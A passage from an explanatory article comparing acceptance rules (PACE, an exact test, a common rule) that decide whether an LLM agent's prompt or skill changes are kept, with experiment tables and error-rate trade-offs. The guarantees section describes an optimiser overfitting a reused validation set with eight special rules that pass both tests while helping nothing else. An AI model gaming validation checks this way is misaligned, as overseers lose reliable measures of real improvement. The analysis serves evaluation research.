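4. If the instances run out first, it rejects the change.

Eight gains in a row are enough to bring the wealth to 20, because 1.5⁸ = 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With one regression before the wealth reaches 20, the change needs ten gains. Five gains and three regressions leave the wealth at 0.95, slightly below its starting value of 1.

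If a change is useless, gains and regressions are equally likely, so each bet multiplies the wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1 on average. A gambler who quits on reaching 20 therefore still has an average final wealth of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the program checks the wealth, so stopping early is safe. A target of 1/α limits the risk of accepting a useless change to α, so a target of 20 limits it to 5%.

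ZayxShawn tested PACE with small Qwen2.5 models, which solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their prompt. The development set had 40 problems, and ZayxShawn checked the accepted changes on 120 others. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so one proposal, to remove that instruction, was certain to help. The table shows averages over five runs. A false acceptance is an accepted change that didn't raise accuracy on the 120 problems.

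| Model | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters | Common rule | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B parameters | Common rule | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3B parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

In every run, PACE accepted only the one useful change. With the 1.5B model, the common rule ended at the same accuracy as PACE, so its false acceptances did no lasting harm. With the 3B model, the common rule did much worse in some runs, but the results varied so much that the average difference of 20 points could be due to chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of instances also accepted only the useful change, so these results support significance testing in general more than betting in particular. PACE did use about 18% fewer runs than the common rule.

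The false acceptance rates are approximate. A change with no effect has slightly less than an even chance of raising the score on 120 problems, so the check would count some useless changes as real improvements. It would also count some small improvements as false acceptances.

A second experiment was closer to ordinary use, because the starting prompt had no planted fault and the models answered with some randomness. Across three runs with each model, the common rule accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The smallest model, with 0.5B parameters, lost 4.9 points of accuracy. In all three runs combined, PACE accepted one change with the 0.5B model, one with the 1.5B model, and none with the largest. The published false rate of 33% for the two smaller models appears to mean that both changes were false. PACE's record of no false acceptances therefore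 applies only to the experiment with the planted fault.

### What the guarantees cover

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an optimiser that proposes 200 useless changes could have up to ten accepted on average. The actual number is often lower. With 40 instances and a churn of 20%, a typical candidate changes about eight results, which is rarely enough for the wealth to reach 20. A useless change then passes 0.3% of the time, so 200 of them would produce fewer than one false acceptance on average, compared with about 86 under the common rule.

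Wang (2026), in *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, notes a related problem with rules of this type, which also include SGM and SEA. A program may propose five to eight candidates in each round and accept the best. If eight useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 34% of rounds.

The guarantee also assumes that a useless change is as likely to cause a regression as a gain on each new instance. This is reasonable when the instances are fresh, but optimisers reuse one small set. Suppose an optimiser is given the validation instances that the current prompt fails and adds eight special rules that fix eight of them. The new prompt has eight gains and no regressions. SAGE's test gives p = 0.004 with λ = 1, and PACE's wealth reaches 25.6, so both tests pass the change even though it may help on nothing else. ZayxShawn and Wang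 and colleagues both say that their guarantees don't cover the whole run.

Wang uses scores on a second, untouched set of instances to distinguish two reasons why an agent may stop improving. If the rule stops accepting changes, the optimiser can no longer find any that pass. If the validation score keeps rising while the score on the second set stays flat, the validation set no longer provides useful information.

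### The cost of missing real improvements

A rule that rarely accepts useless changes also rejects many useful ones. The table shows how often three rules accept a change on a validation set of 40 fresh instances with 20% churn. The exact test is SAGE's significance test with λ = 1 and a level of 0.05.

| True effect on accuracy | Common rule | Exact test | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point loss | 18% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
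| No effect | 43% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 5-point gain | 70% | 9% | 2% |
| 10-point gain | 90% | 26% | 8% |
| 20-point gain, no regressions | over 99.9% | 92% | 56% |

PACE misses most gains of 10 points in this example. It did well in ZayxShawn's main experiment because removing the harmful instruction raised accuracy by more than 50 points. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, the common rule gained 18 points on average and PACE gained 14. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. On batches of 40 tasks, the common rule accepted a real gain of 7.5 points in 96% of decisions, while an exact test accepted it in only 8%.

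Whether a stricter rule gives better results depends on the mix of proposed changes. Suppose some changes would raise accuracy by 5 points, some would lower it by 5 points, and the rest would have no effect. By the figures in the table, the common rule then produces higher average accuracy than the exact test unless harmful changes outnumber helpful ones by more than about 3.4 to 1. The common rule does better than one might expect from its false acceptances because most of the changes it wrongly accepts have no effect.

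The calculation assumes that every decision uses fresh instances and that a regression is no worse than a missed gain. A business may care much more about failing a customer it used to serve correctly than about failing one it has never been able to help. The calculation also does not count the fact that useless changes make a prompt longer and harder to check. Strict rules make more sense when these simplifications matter, or when most proposals are harmful.

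A strict rule sometimes accepts no changes, as happened with one learning method tested on CLR-Bench. This can happen when practice scores are all-or-nothing. *Cortex* (2026) describes an acceptance test for coding agents that first tries each new skill on tasks the agent has been failing. It ran this test on 20 placebo skills that should have had no effect. For eight of them, the agent failed the practice tasks in every run, with and without the skill, and no skill could have shown a gain on those tasks. Partial credit or easier practice tasks would help.

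Practising only on failed tasks also has the opposite weakness of hiding a skill's harm, because a skill can cause a regression only on a task that the agent would otherwise pass. GRASP partly avoids both problems by mixing failed and passed tasks.

Cortex also has a check that needs no statistics, which rejects any skill the agent never opened during the test. At least nine candidates appeared to improve the results by one run on one task even though the agent hadn't opened them. The check could occasionally reject a useful skill, since Tank and Nama found signs that a skill's description alone can change what an agent does.

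### Kinds of instance that the rule never sees

All of these rules use only validation results, so they can't detect a regression on a kind of instance missing from the validation set. If the airline's 60 tickets were all unflown, the 24-hour rule would fix the 12 wrong refusals and break nothing. The exact test would give p = 0.0002, PACE's wealth would reach 20 after the eighth gain, and the change would use none of the regression budget.

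An acceptance rule can have little effect on new kinds of task. Moll and colleagues added GRASP's rule to five other learning methods, and all five improved on test tasks of familiar types, by 1.6 to 15.0 points. On types of task that were absent from training, the average change was −0.1 points. GRASP's own score on the new types rose from 27.2% to 50.9% when the researchers added the rule, although scores varied by 20 points or more between runs. Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to GRASP's small library, in which the program can revise or delete old skills as well as add new ones.
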